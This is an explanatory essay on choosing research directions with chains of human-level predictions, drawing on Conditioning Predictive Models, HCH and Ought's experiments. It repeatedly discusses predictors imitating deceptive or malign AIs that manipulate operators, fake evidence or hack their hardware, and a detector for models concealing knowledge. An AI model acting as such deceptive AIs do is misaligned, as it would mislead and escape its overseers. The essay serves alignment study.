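# Choosing research directions with chains of human-level predictions

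## What a chain of human-level predictions is, and why it needs direction

A chain of human-level predictions is a proposed way to get research from a powerful AI model without asking it for anything superhuman. Each link in the chain is a request for work that a person or group of people could plausibly have written without AI, such as a literature review, a list of open problems, an experimental design or a critique of a draft. The operators organise many of these requests so that together they carry out a research programme.

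The idea belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argued for human-level requests on safety grounds, using alignment research as their running example of a task worth delegating. They wrote much less about who decides what to research.

### Predictors and conditioning

A predictor is a model that outputs what would most likely appear, given some text or observations. Language models start out as predictors. In pre-training, developers train the model on huge quantities of text until it predicts each next fragment well. To do this, it must capture a good deal about the world behind the text, including who writes what and in what circumstances.

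Conditioning means choosing what to show the predictor so that it predicts a particular kind of document. Hubinger and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it continued with a short essay explaining that no single solution exists. This is a sensible prediction, since most documents with that title would contain no solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title (ARC is an alignment research group), the model's continuation announced a full solution and began to outline one. The model had the same abilities both times, but the new title made a different sort of author more likely.

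The outline did not solve alignment, because people can condition a predictor only on observations. They can show it a document that claims to contain a solution, but they can't condition it on the fact that the solution works. Similarly, an operator can show the predictor a glowing review of a research plan, but the plan may still be bad.

Observations can also be spread over time, which the paper suggests could be a way to get research from a predictor. If the predictor is shown a researcher starting a project and asked what the researcher has produced a year later, a good prediction has to reflect roughly what happened in between. Prompts are the simplest way to condition a predictor, but the paper also counts fine-tuning (further training on selected material) as conditioning, as long as the result is still a predictor.

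### Why the requests stay human-level

Hubinger and colleagues think that conditioning a predictor on a brilliant researcher, or on a textbook from 2050, becomes dangerous. A predictor outputs documents that some process in the world might have produced, and asking for a better document changes which process is most likely. For example, an exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 most likely came from exceptional human players, whereas a sufficiently strong game from 2022 almost certainly came from a machine. As AI systems improve, the same thing happens with essays, proofs and research papers.

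An AI author is a problem because the AI may be misaligned. Suppose someone asks the predictor for a full solution to alignment, dated one year from now. Humans are very unlikely to produce one by then. It is also unlikely that a deceptive AI would publish a fake solution to manipulate its readers, so the predictor has to compare two small probabilities. The further the request goes beyond what humans do, the less likely a human author becomes relative to a deceptive AI. How quickly this shift makes the AI the more likely author depends on the prior probability the predictor gives each. If the AI does become more likely, the operators receive the predictor's best guess at a text written to manipulate them.

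The predictor itself may be far from superintelligent, but that doesn't reduce the risk much. The paper compares it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should follow that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human. The risk also doesn't depend on the training data containing any malign AI, because the model only has to represent the possibility of one. Operators can make human authors more likely, for instance by conditioning on a disaster that destroys the factories that make AI chips. But a sufficiently capable AI that already existed could fake the news of the disaster, so this kind of conditioning can never bring the risk below the probability that such an AI already exists.

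There is a little evidence that models make this sort of inference. GPT-3.5, asked to continue an article on the future of AI, finished by naming "an AI writer" as the author. This is only one sample, and the authors note that fine-tuning may have biased the model towards calling itself an AI. The argument also requires the predictor to treat the request as real evidence about the world. A model might instead treat an outlandish request as a prompt somebody typed and predict a longer prompt, which would be useless but not dangerous. The case for caution therefore rests mainly on reasoning about what an accurate predictor would do, with little evidence from the behavior of actual models.

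### From median human to max human

The authors' most conservative remedy is to "ask for less". The lowest limit they consider is the median human level, meaning what an ordinary person would produce. They suggest that, without precautions, asking for anything above that level may be unsafe. Careful conditioning might raise the limit to what they call max human, which is anything a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, say five years.

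Within that range, they advise against asking for more than the model can deliver, since a more demanding request makes an AI author more likely without improving the output. They suggest listing conditionals from likely to unlikely, measuring how the output improves down the list, and stopping when it no longer does. This works well for code but less well for research directions, where the measurement could take years.

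A predictor could do a lot of useful research even well below the max human level. Hubinger and colleagues imagine one that repeatedly predicts a single researcher who slept well and is in a good mood, so that the operators can use that person's best research days for brainstorming, experimental design and criticism. Asking for work beyond max human, the most that any conceivable group of humans could do, almost guarantees that the model predicts an AI doing it, and they know of no way to condition around this. They hope that the first transformative models can do what is needed without exceeding that level, and that people can then use those models to align the stronger ones that follow.

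A chain of predictions, each capped at human level, is meant to achieve more than any single prediction could, much as a university gets more done than any one of its professors. But feeding a predictor's outputs back into it can make later inputs look like the work of an AI, so the way the links connect affects safety as well as usefulness.

### Whether current models are still predictors

All of this treats language models as predictors, which Hubinger and colleagues say is an assumption. The alternatives they list range from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent. When they wrote, pre-training used the vast majority of training compute, and they guessed that fine-tuning mostly brought out abilities the models already had.

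The doubtful case was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward a model for outputs that people rate highly. The trained model may still be a predictor, but one that now predicts only one kind of document. The authors called this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and judged it plausible but uncertain. If it is false, the precautions above stop working, because a system that pursues reward will keep pursuing it whatever author the prompt suggests.

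Developers have scaled up reinforcement learning heavily since 2023, which makes the assumption look shakier. A serious counterargument is Anthropic's 2026 *persona selection model*, which holds that a model answering a user is simulating a character called the Assistant, and that this basic picture survives the training that comes after pre-training. In the longer technical version, Anthropic compares language models to actors or authors with a vast repertoire of characters. Yet the version on the forum LessWrong lists as an open question how far models stay persona-like as reinforcement learning continues to scale. One commenter there pointed to the *AI 2027* scenario, in which reinforcement learning starts to matter a great deal as its compute overtakes that of pre-training.

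Even if Anthropic is right, the operators of a chain would have to be able to steer the model away from the Assistant and towards a human author, and trust that the steering worked. The Assistant, however human-like, is an AI character, and Hubinger and colleagues want to avoid predictions of AI characters. Experiments on today's assistants therefore give only indirect evidence about a chain of true predictions, though they provide most of the evidence available.

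### Research taste

The safety rule limits what can be requested but doesn't determine which requests to make. Someone has to decide that, and for now it seems to be people. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which looked at agents inside four frontier AI laboratories and found no evidence that any of the laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

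Keeping humans in charge of direction works well while the chain is slow. But nearly every link involves decisions, and people who must approve each one soon become the bottleneck. If the chain is to decide instead, it has to do so through human-level requests. Requesting the agenda that a flawless judge would choose has the same authorship problem as requesting a flawless proof. But humans write research agendas all the time, so requesting an ordinary one is about as safe as a request can be, though it is harder to know whether an ordinary agenda is good enough.

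Research taste is the judgement people use in open-ended research decisions where no quick check shows which option is right. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to judging what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gives an example from programming. A clean piece of code and a hasty one pass the same tests today, and the benefit of the clean one comes only later, each time somebody changes the program.

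That paper also gives a formal version. Let h be everything that has happened before the choice, c₁ and c₂ the two candidate directions, and U a score for whatever each direction eventually yields. Good taste then means picking the candidate with the higher expected score, E[U | h, cᵢ], before either has been tried. All the difficulty is in choosing U. Test results are good enough for a piece of software, but there is no agreed score for a research agenda, and any substitute, such as citations, distorts the comparison in its own way.

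*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste in language models, divides it into strategic taste, which is used to choose a problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is used to choose which experiment to run and interpret the result.

A made-up programme shows where each arises. Suppose a laboratory wants its chain to find ways of catching a language model that conceals something it knows. Prioritising this question over, say, how to stop thieves from copying the model is agenda setting, which means deciding which broad questions the programme should answer. Problem selection comes next, within that agenda. The chain could study the model's internal activity, cross-examine the model, or build test models with planted secrets so that anyone can score a detection method against a known answer. Suppose it chooses planted secrets. Both decisions are strategic, and a year may pass before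 anyone can tell whether they were good. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) also locates research taste at this early point, where researchers must pick a branch before they have any reliable short-term objective.

The next choices are tactical: which secrets to plant, how many test models to train, and which honest models to use as controls. Results arrive within days. The detector finds nine secrets out of ten, but it also flags honest models whenever the conversation turns to medicine. Checking whether bad controls explain the false alarms is tactical, but deciding whether the false alarms deserve their own project is strategic again, and *TastyBench* also classes it that way. So a laboratory cannot set the strategy on the first day and leave only tactics to the chain, because the results keep raising new strategic questions.

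### Stalling, wandering and consensus

A chain with poor taste can fail even when every link looks competent. It may stall, producing more work without making progress on its agenda. In the example, it builds a fortieth detector, tests it on the same ten secrets and scores half a point higher than the thirty-ninth. Or it may wander, moving away from the agenda without any decision to change it. The false alarms about medicine lead to a study of how models express medical uncertainty, which leads to a benchmark of clinical advice. Each step is a reasonable follow-up to the one before, but the work no longer has anything to do with concealment.

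The remaining concern is that the chain will settle on consensus directions, the ones most researchers in a field would name, regardless of their value. Predictors seem especially prone to this, because if someone asks one what a field should do next, the most likely continuation is the document most of the field would write. Consensus directions may well be right, and a chain that pursued them quickly would be worth having. But it wouldn't help if the field had overlooked something important, and overlooked problems are a large part of why people want better judgement.

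Current models do show this pull. Kanke gave six of them seven recent papers on language processing and asked for five cheap experiments at a time, using the paper as inspiration for novel research. Judged by three AI reviewers, 66% of the completed experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and only 5% opened a new direction. Of all 415 proposals, 44% matched obvious follow-ups that the same models had listed from the paper alone. For one paper, on a faster way of generating text, the four larger models worked both alone and in teams, and all eight attempts put the same check of the paper's correctness argument first.

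A model given a single paper is likely to propose follow-ups to it, so the 5% probably understates what the models could do with a freer brief. This tendency also varied by model. Two of the six, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, supplied two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a way the reviewers found non-obvious. But the reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for proposals from the more conventional Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, so departing from the consensus appears to be a different skill from having good taste.

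Zhong and colleagues found a different weakness. They had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from a 2025 snapshot of the literature, then compared the proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models readily picked up a community's tasks and methods but rarely proposed the concrete approaches it went on to pursue. Giving them more context about the field or generating more proposals closed little of the gap. This suggests that models find a field's broad directions fairly easily but struggle to turn a direction into a plan. However, the benchmark rewards agreement with what the community did, so a proposal better than the community's own choices would count as a miss.

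## Splitting the choice of direction into requests a human could answer

A complete research agenda involves dozens of judgements, and a predictor asked to write one will probably repeat what the field usually says. Smaller requests give the operators more control. They can ask what nobody knows yet, how hard each unknown would be to settle and what the answer would be good for, then use the replies to choose a direction. This only works if a person could answer each request without already knowing everything else.

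### Five requests for one question

The laboratory that wants to detect when a language model is concealing information could split the decision about what to study next into five requests.

| Request | Information it needs | When a mistake shows | Could a newcomer answer it in a few hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the important unknowns | Recent papers, plus what people tried and never published | An omission may never show | Yes, mostly by copying the open problems that papers name |
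| Estimate how tractable each one is | How long similar experiments took, including the failures | Within months if the estimate is too optimistic, perhaps never if it is too pessimistic | Poorly, without a record of past projects |
| Say what would change if each were answered | The laboratory's plans | When the result arrives and nobody acts on it | Yes, given the plans |
| Compare the candidates | All the answers so far | Rarely, since the laboratory pursues only one of them | Yes, as far as the summaries allow |
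| Choose one | The comparisons, the budget and what other groups are doing | After a year or more | Yes, by taking the top candidate, but a newcomer couldn't tell when to overrule the ranking |

Suppose the list of unknowns has two entries. One is whether a detector trained on planted secrets also catches secrets that a model picked up in ordinary training. The other is whether a model learns to evade a detector that developers use repeatedly. The third request is the easiest to do well. If detectors trained on planted secrets fail on natural ones, the laboratory has to stop trusting the detectors' scores, and if they succeed, it can keep building on those scores. The question is worth asking because the two answers lead to different actions, and any question whose answers would all leave the plans unchanged can be dropped.

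Tractability is harder to judge. Someone who expects the first project to take three months will find out if it takes a year. But if they estimate three years, nobody will start the project or learn that it would have taken only three months. Over time, the laboratory will correct only the estimates that were too optimistic.

The list matters most because everything later depends on it. If it leaves out the most important unknown, the laboratory will study the wrong thing even if the other four requests are answered perfectly.

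### The argument from past agendas

There is reason to expect the split to work, because until very recently people set every research agenda without help from AI, so every judgement behind those agendas was within human reach. The max human level is also a generous limit. If the requests fail to produce a good agenda, the ban on superhuman judgement is probably not the cause.

The argument assumes that future agendas will be no harder to choose than past ones, which may be false for the alignment of systems smarter than people. It also relies on the agendas that people remember. A field can make progress because hundreds of researchers pursue different directions and a few turn out to be right, even if none of them had especially good judgement. A chain that selects one direction and follows it wouldn't have that advantage.

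The bigger problem is that some judgments a human can make take much longer than an afternoon. People who set good research agendas have usually spent years in their field. They remember which experiments failed, which published results nobody could reproduce and which odd findings kept coming back. Little of this knowledge fits into a request, and some of it was never written down.

A predictor may not need it in the request, however. When the operators condition on a document by someone with thirty years in the field, the predictor can draw on whatever it has learned about how such people think. A short request can therefore make use of that experience, provided that the experience left enough traces in text. Most of the theory and experiments on splitting up thought address a separate question, which is whether many people with little experience could do the same job.

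### Factored cognition and HCH

Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve complex intellectual problems by dividing them into small, self-contained tasks. In the strict version, someone working on a piece of a physics problem doesn't need to know that the problem is about physics. The five requests above are looser, because each still mentions the research question.

Paul Christiano described the best-known theoretical version in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He imagines a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

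Each Hugh could answer the questions he finds easy and split the rest into smaller ones. If every Hugh passed the question on unchanged, nobody would ever do any work. If the top Hugh is asked what the laboratory should study next, he might ask for the main unknowns about detectors. A copy below him might ask about one type of detector, and a copy below that might read a single paper. Each answer then goes back to the Hugh who asked for it.

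Ought, a research organisation that studied factored cognition, described two finite versions in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. In the recursive one, the helpers share a fixed limit of n calls, and removing the limit gives HCH. In the iterative one, people take turns. If H is a person's short stretch of work and x is the problem, three turns look like this:

H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

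The innermost person starts with blank notes and knows that two turns remain. Each person after that gets the problem and the previous notes, so the method depends on whether people can write and read useful notes in the time they have.

Christiano also defined a version in which a prediction algorithm P replaces the copies. Its output is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting the same system. This is close to a chain of human-level predictions. It can't be more capable than P, and Christiano's intuition was that it would probably be less capable. If he is right, a chain won't use all of the model's own judgement about directions.

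Christiano was more optimistic about what the ideal version could do. A commenter asked how far ten levels of people would get, with a day and ten questions each. Christiano guessed that they could roughly go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could also pass around references to one another's work. Such a tree would use about 1.1 billion person-days of labour, or three million years. He added that most people were less optimistic, and the commenter pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Nobody in the tree would know the subject well, so any expertise the tree had would need to lie in how their answers were combined.

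### Ramanujan's intuition

Alex Zhu pressed this point in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* by imagining an AI theorem prover that reasons like Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for sudden insights. For HCH to work as Christiano hoped, it would have to "epistemically dominate" this prover, which roughly means knowing everything the prover knows. Zhu saw no reason to expect explicit verbal steps to reproduce the intuitions behind Ramanujan's results, especially since no later mathematician seems to have reasoned in his style.

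Zhu accepted that explicit steps are good enough for checking the results, and mathematicians have now proved nearly all of them. That may be enough in mathematics, because one system can propose a result by intuition and another can check it. Research directions have no proofs, so a chain that can't reproduce an expert's intuition about a direction can't easily check it either.

One commenter thought HCH might succeed by working out how the theorem prover works and then copying its methods. But Christiano had assumed that HCH would need only a modest multiple of the other system's resources, and understanding an opaque algorithm could take vastly more and might require new theory.

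Another reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* disputes that Ramanujan's insights were so mysterious. In one of Zhu's examples, the houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, and the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that covered every solution. The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2, which can be rewritten as

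(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, and continued fractions are the standard way to solve it. For a street with 50 to 500 houses, the answer is house 204 out of 288. The commenter thinks an experienced mathematician could spot the equation within a minute, and continued fractions were a major theme of Ramanujan's work. His famous remark about the number 1729 also seems to have come from an old notebook entry.

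On this account, Ramanujan's intuition was largely what a brilliant person gains from hundreds or thousands of hours in one area. The commenter concludes that anything able to imitate today's best mathematicians could imitate him too. That is encouraging for a predictor conditioned on an expert, but it doesn't help a tree of people with one day each, since none of them has spent that long in the area.

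### Experiments with people

Ought tested both arrangements on human volunteers. In autumn 2018, 103 programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before handing over to someone new. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

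This was a poor result, but the organisers didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. They also spread the players thinly, and few had time to develop a strategy. The details are more useful than the score. One participant described opening ten pages of notes and spending the whole turn reading them. Players made progress more easily when an earlier player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On one problem, a wrong line of code went uncorrected through to the end of a chain of 41 people.

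A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so much of that delay wouldn't affect a chain. An error like the wrong line of code could still affect it, because later workers tend to build on what they receive. For the laboratory, the equivalent would be a bad assumption in the list of unknowns, and no computer would reject the final answer because of it.

The second experiment came closer to judging a case for a research direction. Ought (2020) asked experts to each read a film review and make a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Each expert then supported their claim with smaller claims and quotations, while another expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each assessed one step of the argument. The argument counted as valid only if every step passed.

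Judges who saw no evidence performed at chance. Across 49 arguments, accuracy reached 65% when they saw quotations and 69% when the argument also had intermediate claims. These figures overstate the judges' accuracy because the researchers chose the scoring rules for each format after seeing the data. Even with those rules, judges who saw the arguments with intermediate claims accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims. Accuracy fell to 55% under a rule that used the median judge and a stricter threshold. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' opinions.

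Many errors came from missing context. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review makes clear that they are immature adults, but the clues are scattered, so no short quotation shows this. Ought also examined nine false claims that judges had accepted, and found that in eight cases the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing.

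Judges would have the same trouble with a case for a research direction. "Detectors trained on planted secrets score 90%" and "the laboratory needs a detector by spring" can both be true and seem to support building more such detectors, but someone has to notice that no one has tested them on natural secrets. The review was also only about a page long, so an expert could settle the answer by reading all of it. No one can settle which research direction was best that way, because the answer depends on the field's future.

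### Wentworth's criticism

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks these results were predictable. In a deliberately one-sided rant, he argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly humans divide intellectual work. Good coordination is rare, and so are clean boundaries between tasks. A lawyer and a business owner will usually write a worse contract together than one person who understands both the law and the business. For centuries, companies have had strong reasons to fix this, but they still have no general solution.

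In a large tree of helpers, he argues, some will send up messages claiming that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. Helpers pass the most persuasive messages furthest up, whether or not they are true, even if every helper is trying to be useful. In a chain that chooses research directions, an exciting description of a mediocre project could beat a dull description of a good one at every level, even if nobody loses sight of the original goal.

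Defenders replied that economists trace many inefficiencies in real organisations to conflicting interests, and that copies of one helper have no careers to protect. Wentworth answered that he had seen coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing but still had to find out what each other's work was worth and what it cost.

The defenders' best point was that a team of identical models only has to practice and develop a procedure once, while a company has to teach its procedures to every employee. Wentworth accepted this, though he thought that anyone whose proposal relies on it should say so and test it on people first. He was less impressed by the suggestion that a tree could be astronomically large, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

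Both sides agreed that some work divides well, such as work on production lines. Wentworth objected that alignment would need almost every subproblem to divide well, and that one that didn't could undo the benefit of dividing the rest. Choosing a direction seems fairly hard to divide. Someone estimating tractability might report that catching every natural secret would take five years. Someone else, looking only at the laboratory's plans, might know that it needs to catch only the dangerous ones, which could take six months. Neither can see that the question should change, though an experienced researcher who knew both facts might see it at once.

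This is a reason not to make the five requests much smaller, but it doesn't rule out using them. A current model can take the papers, the plans and the record of past projects in one request, so there is little reason to leave most of them out. The operators could also let the model send a candidate back for rewording during the comparison, instead of treating the list as final.

### Dividing the work to suit the model

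Even a division that works well for people may not suit a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues expect that predictive models will need to reason in several steps to be competitive, partly because splitting a task into easier subtasks gives the model more total computation. To get the full benefit, the model has to split a problem into parts that are easy for the model, but a model predicting a human will split it as that human would.

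For instance, a researcher looking for neglected problems might read ten papers closely and call two colleagues. A model might do better by extracting and grouping the stated limitations of 2,000 papers. It might also need far more help than the researcher in turning a broad direction into a concrete method, which is the weakness Zhong and colleagues found. If the model followed the researcher's plan, it would read too few papers and have too few intermediate steps for developing the method.

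Hubinger and colleagues offer two partial remedies. One is for the operators to condition on a person or group with strengths and weaknesses like the model's, since people vary a lot. But someone who reads 2,000 papers overnight and then can't design a simple experiment doesn't sound much like a person, so the predictor may conclude that the supposed human is an AI, which the human-level limit was meant to prevent.

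Alternatively, the operators could keep an ordinary human author and have that person plan work for an AI to do. The author remains plausible, but the request now implies that capable AIs exist in the author's world, which makes it more likely that one of them influenced the text. The paper suggests that this may be less dangerous than the first remedy, but still treats the mismatch as a serious problem.

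The operators could also split the choice into requests themselves, since they can measure what the model is good at and reuse the same plan many times. This would take some effort at first, and they would need to revise the plan for each new model. They would also still have to check that each request would lead the predictor to predict a human's answer. For example, people would normally use a machine to group the limitations of 2,000 papers by tomorrow morning.

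## Connecting the requests: in sequence or in parallel

Researchers usually choose their next direction based on their last result. For example, the laboratory can't sensibly choose its next project until it has tested its planted-secrets detector on natural secrets. If the detector fails, the next job is to find out what it was responding to. If it works, the laboratory can study whether models learn to evade it.

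Putting the output of each request into the next avoids the need to plan for every result in advance, which soon becomes impractical. If each result leaves four plausible next projects, there are 1,024 possible routes after five results, and the laboratory will follow only one. But Hubinger and colleagues advise against chaining requests this way because it changes the predictor's guess about who is writing.

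### Why feeding results back is dangerous

Suppose that on 1 January the operators ask for the papers a laboratory will publish over the coming year. The result looks like sensible human work, and they now want the second year's papers. If they leave the dates on the first year's papers and ask what comes next, the predictor has to predict a later world, which is more likely to contain a powerful deceptive AI. If they present those papers as already existing on 1 January, the date stays early, but a year of research has appeared all at once. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this is less likely than the same research appearing over a year, and that feeding outputs back compounds the improbability.

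The sudden research could also be the work of a hidden superintelligent AI, a possibility to which the predictor always gives some small probability. Every import makes the human explanation less likely without weakening the AI explanation.

To illustrate how fast this could happen with made-up numbers, suppose the predictor assigns a one in a million chance that such an AI exists, and a one in a thousand chance that a year of research would appear overnight without one. After one import, the human explanation is about 1,000 times as likely as the AI. After two, they are about equally likely, and after three, the AI is about 1,000 times as likely.

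This calculation assumes that the AI would stage exactly the documents the operators use, which the authors admit is too pessimistic. It also treats every import as unexpected, though the predictor should eventually infer that a predictive model like itself wrote the research. The authors still consider this dangerous, since the predictor may not infer that the other model is aligned. An earlier forum post on the same approach, *Conditioning generative models with restrictions*, considers repeatedly importing research from five years ahead and concludes that this "almost guarantees" the involvement of a powerful AI.

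Feedback can also make the chain useless without making it malign. If the predictor infers that it is predicting its own output, anything it writes counts as a correct prediction, so a correct prediction no longer has to be useful research. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that models will be better at recognising their own text than at writing text that can't be recognised as theirs, because some features of the real world are easier to check than to fake.

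The GPT-3.5 article that ended by naming "an AI writer" may be an example of this. When the authors asked for a name at the beginning instead, the model answered "Sophia", so its own article may have changed its guess. Another explanation the authors offer is that a line about authorship so late in an article may be typical of AI-written articles.

They also worry that a model more agentic than a pure predictor might choose early outputs that make the later ones easier to predict. In a research chain, that would favour projects with foreseeable results, which are often the least worth doing.

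The authors conclude that the ban on naive feedback rules out most factored cognition, since it depends on passing answers between workers. A predictor can still benefit from step-by-step reasoning if the steps stay inside one request. A predicted researcher can reason for 20 pages at an ordinary pace without any finished work appearing unexplained.

How strongly real models react to feedback is an open question. Hubinger and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how chaining prompts changes the probability a model gives to the sentence "this was written by an AI". Operators could measure this probability after every link and stop if it rose. A low probability would be reassuring only if the model's answer about who wrote the text matched the author it was actually imitating.

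### Parallel runs and their risks

The proposed alternative is to run many requests in parallel. Each run starts from a plausible situation, covers a short period and receives no output from the other runs, so the predictor doesn't have to account for a large amount of research appearing suddenly in any single run. The operators can also ask the predictor for promising ways to divide up the work.

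*Conditioning generative models with restrictions* describes three kinds of run that could work in parallel. The operators can ask for the next five years of posts on an alignment forum, for the same five years with researchers spending more time on a problem the operators think is important, or for what people at the end of the five years wish they had worked on instead. The last is the most useful for choosing a direction, since it offers some hindsight about an agenda before anyone has spent years on it. But this hindsight is a prediction, and the predictor may be wrong about how the agenda would have gone.

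Many runs also mean many chances of a bad one. If each run independently has a probability p of imitating a deceptive AI, the chance that at least one of n runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run has a probability p = 0.001 of being bad, the chance of at least one bad run is about 1% for 10 runs, 10% for 100, 50% for 700 and 63% for 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at roughly 1/p runs, here 1,000, because the operators should expect one bad run on average in that many.

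The runs may not be independent, however. Suppose the predictor has information that settles whether deceptive AIs are likely in the world the operators are asking about, but the operators don't. Then 0.001 is the chance that every run is bad, and 700 runs are no more likely to include a bad one than a single run is. The average number of bad runs is still 0.7, but either all the runs are bad or none are, so any runs the operators use to check a bad one will also be bad. If the predictor lacks this information too, each run is a separate draw and the risk adds up as before.

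The authors think the runs are more likely to succeed or fail together if the requests are similar. This is awkward for choosing directions, because operators who want to explore several agendas need requests that differ.

They also suggest asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. With three independent runs, a bad answer can win only if at least two runs are bad, which happens about three times in a million. Over 700 questions, the chance of accepting any bad answer is about 0.2%, compared with 50% if the operators ask each question once.

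But the operators have made 2,100 runs, which raises the chance that at least one of them imitates a deceptive AI to 88%. This may be acceptable if a bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but not if the output can do damage by itself, for instance because the imitated AI tries to hack the computers it is running on. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors mostly assume that just looking at a malign superintelligence's predicted output is fatal. On that assumption, software would have to count the votes before anyone read the answers.

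Voting also requires answers that can match. Three runs can give the same answer about whether an experiment has a flaw, but three proposals for next year's research will probably all be different. If the proposals do match, the predictor may have given the consensus direction three times. Voting doesn't help when the runs are correlated, because all three fail together.

### Comparing the designs

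A third design combines sequential and parallel requests. After each round, people read the results, check them and rewrite what they want to keep before making the next requests. Suppose the laboratory can make at most 12 requests, each for a month of one team's work.

| Design | What the last request can build on | What understanding it loses | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence of 12 | 11 months of earlier work | Little, if each handover is complete | The imagined world gets less plausible with every link, and early mistakes spread |
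| 12 parallel runs | Only what people knew at the start | Everything the other runs found | The risk of a bad run grows with the number of runs |
| Three rounds of four | Whatever people kept from the first eight runs | Details that readers missed or couldn't check | People must read the outputs, including any manipulative ones |

Making the requests in sequence accumulates the most understanding, although the goal may drift over many handovers. The ban on feedback also forbids this design.

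Parallel runs are individually safer, but 12 runs that each cover the same first month don't add up to a year of research. Several might discover that the detector raises false alarms about medicine, but none would get to the project that explains why. *Conditioning generative models with restrictions* distinguishes broad subjects, which divide into many separate problems, from deep ones, which need one discovery after another. Parallel runs should work well for alignment only if it is broad. Choosing a direction seems mostly deep, because the best choice depends on results that don't exist yet. A purely parallel chain would be good for surveying the first steps of many agendas but would probably stall after them.

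Asking in rounds recovers some of the depth. The same post allows operators to ask a question, read the answer and use it to write new questions, but it rules out recursion, where the predicted people consult the model themselves. For example, if a run suggests that the detector responds to unusual vocabulary, the operators can ask an ordinary researcher how to test for that. The new request contains a good question but not a year of finished research.

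Rewriting doesn't solve the problem when the next request needs the research itself. A person can remove the predictor's style from a year of results, but the results will still seem to have appeared overnight. It is better for a team to repeat the decisive experiment in a real laboratory. The next request can then truthfully describe a result that people produced at a believable speed. The improbability comes from the speed-up, so a chain avoids most of it by adding results no faster than people confirm them. This gives up much of the speed that made the chain attractive, but the chain can still save the laboratory from many projects that weren't worth starting.

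Even real experiments don't remove all of the predictor's influence. Hubinger and colleagues note that each unusual action people take on its advice is evidence that something odd is happening, which makes a manipulative AI slightly more likely in later predictions. They recommend a few actions with broad effects over many narrow ones. A laboratory that started 30 surprising projects in a month would raise this risk quickly.

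Rounds seem the best fit for choosing directions, mainly because the readers keep what they have learned and can use it without writing it all down. But this makes the readers the bottleneck again. The readers are also a poor defence against manipulation if reading a malign text is dangerous, so each run still has to be safe enough before anyone reads its output.

### Imitative amplification

Imitative amplification might be an exception to the ban on feedback. A person answers a question with a model's help, and developers train the model to give that answer directly. They repeat this with the improved model, and in the ideal limit the process approaches HCH. But this trains the model on text it helped write, which makes it more likely to predict AIs in general and itself in particular.

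Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about using amplification with predictors, but they think this version could conceivably work. Partway through training, the model may begin to predict what the finished process will produce. They argue that this should do no harm, because the developers would just get the same result sooner.

The argument fails if the model predicts anything else, such as a malign AI pretending to take part in the process. If even one model predicts a malign AI, it could corrupt all the others, because any model predicting the final result would then also be predicting the malign AI.

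Early predictions could also change the result. If people always split questions into strictly smaller ones, without loops, the process should in theory have only one stable outcome. In practice there may be several, and the early models' predictions could decide which one the process reaches. The authors worry that the models might favour whichever outcome makes the world easiest to predict.

Questions about research direction are especially prone to loops. Someone who wants to know which problem matters most may ask which one the best researchers would choose, and the helper may answer by asking which problem matters most, so any answer can be used to justify itself. The loop ends if the questions lead to facts, such as how long the last detector took to build, but facts alone don't determine what is worth studying.

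### Later replies

Just over a year after the paper, *The case for predictive models* defended the approach but conceded that it had received little discussion and that even the paper's authors had mostly moved to other areas. One commenter still expected the imitation of deceptive AIs to be a major problem if future systems resemble present ones. Another doubted that the precautions were worthwhile. If a model could speed up safety research tenfold when used without restrictions, developers who kept the restrictions might have to wait two more generations for the same help, and the later model would be much more dangerous.

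The reply was that larger models are coming anyway and will bring risks that don't appear in today's models. That is a good reason to study the risks, but it doesn't remove the drawback. Running the requests in parallel makes the drawback worse, because a chain that can't build on its own results needs a stronger model to do the same work.

The sceptic also argued that people who keep adjusting a prompt until the output looks better no longer know what they are conditioning on. This is a problem for rounds, where the natural response to a disappointing answer is to reword the request. After ten rewordings, the operators may like the research direction they get but not know what kind of author the predictor was imitating.

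## Generating candidate directions that are not just the consensus

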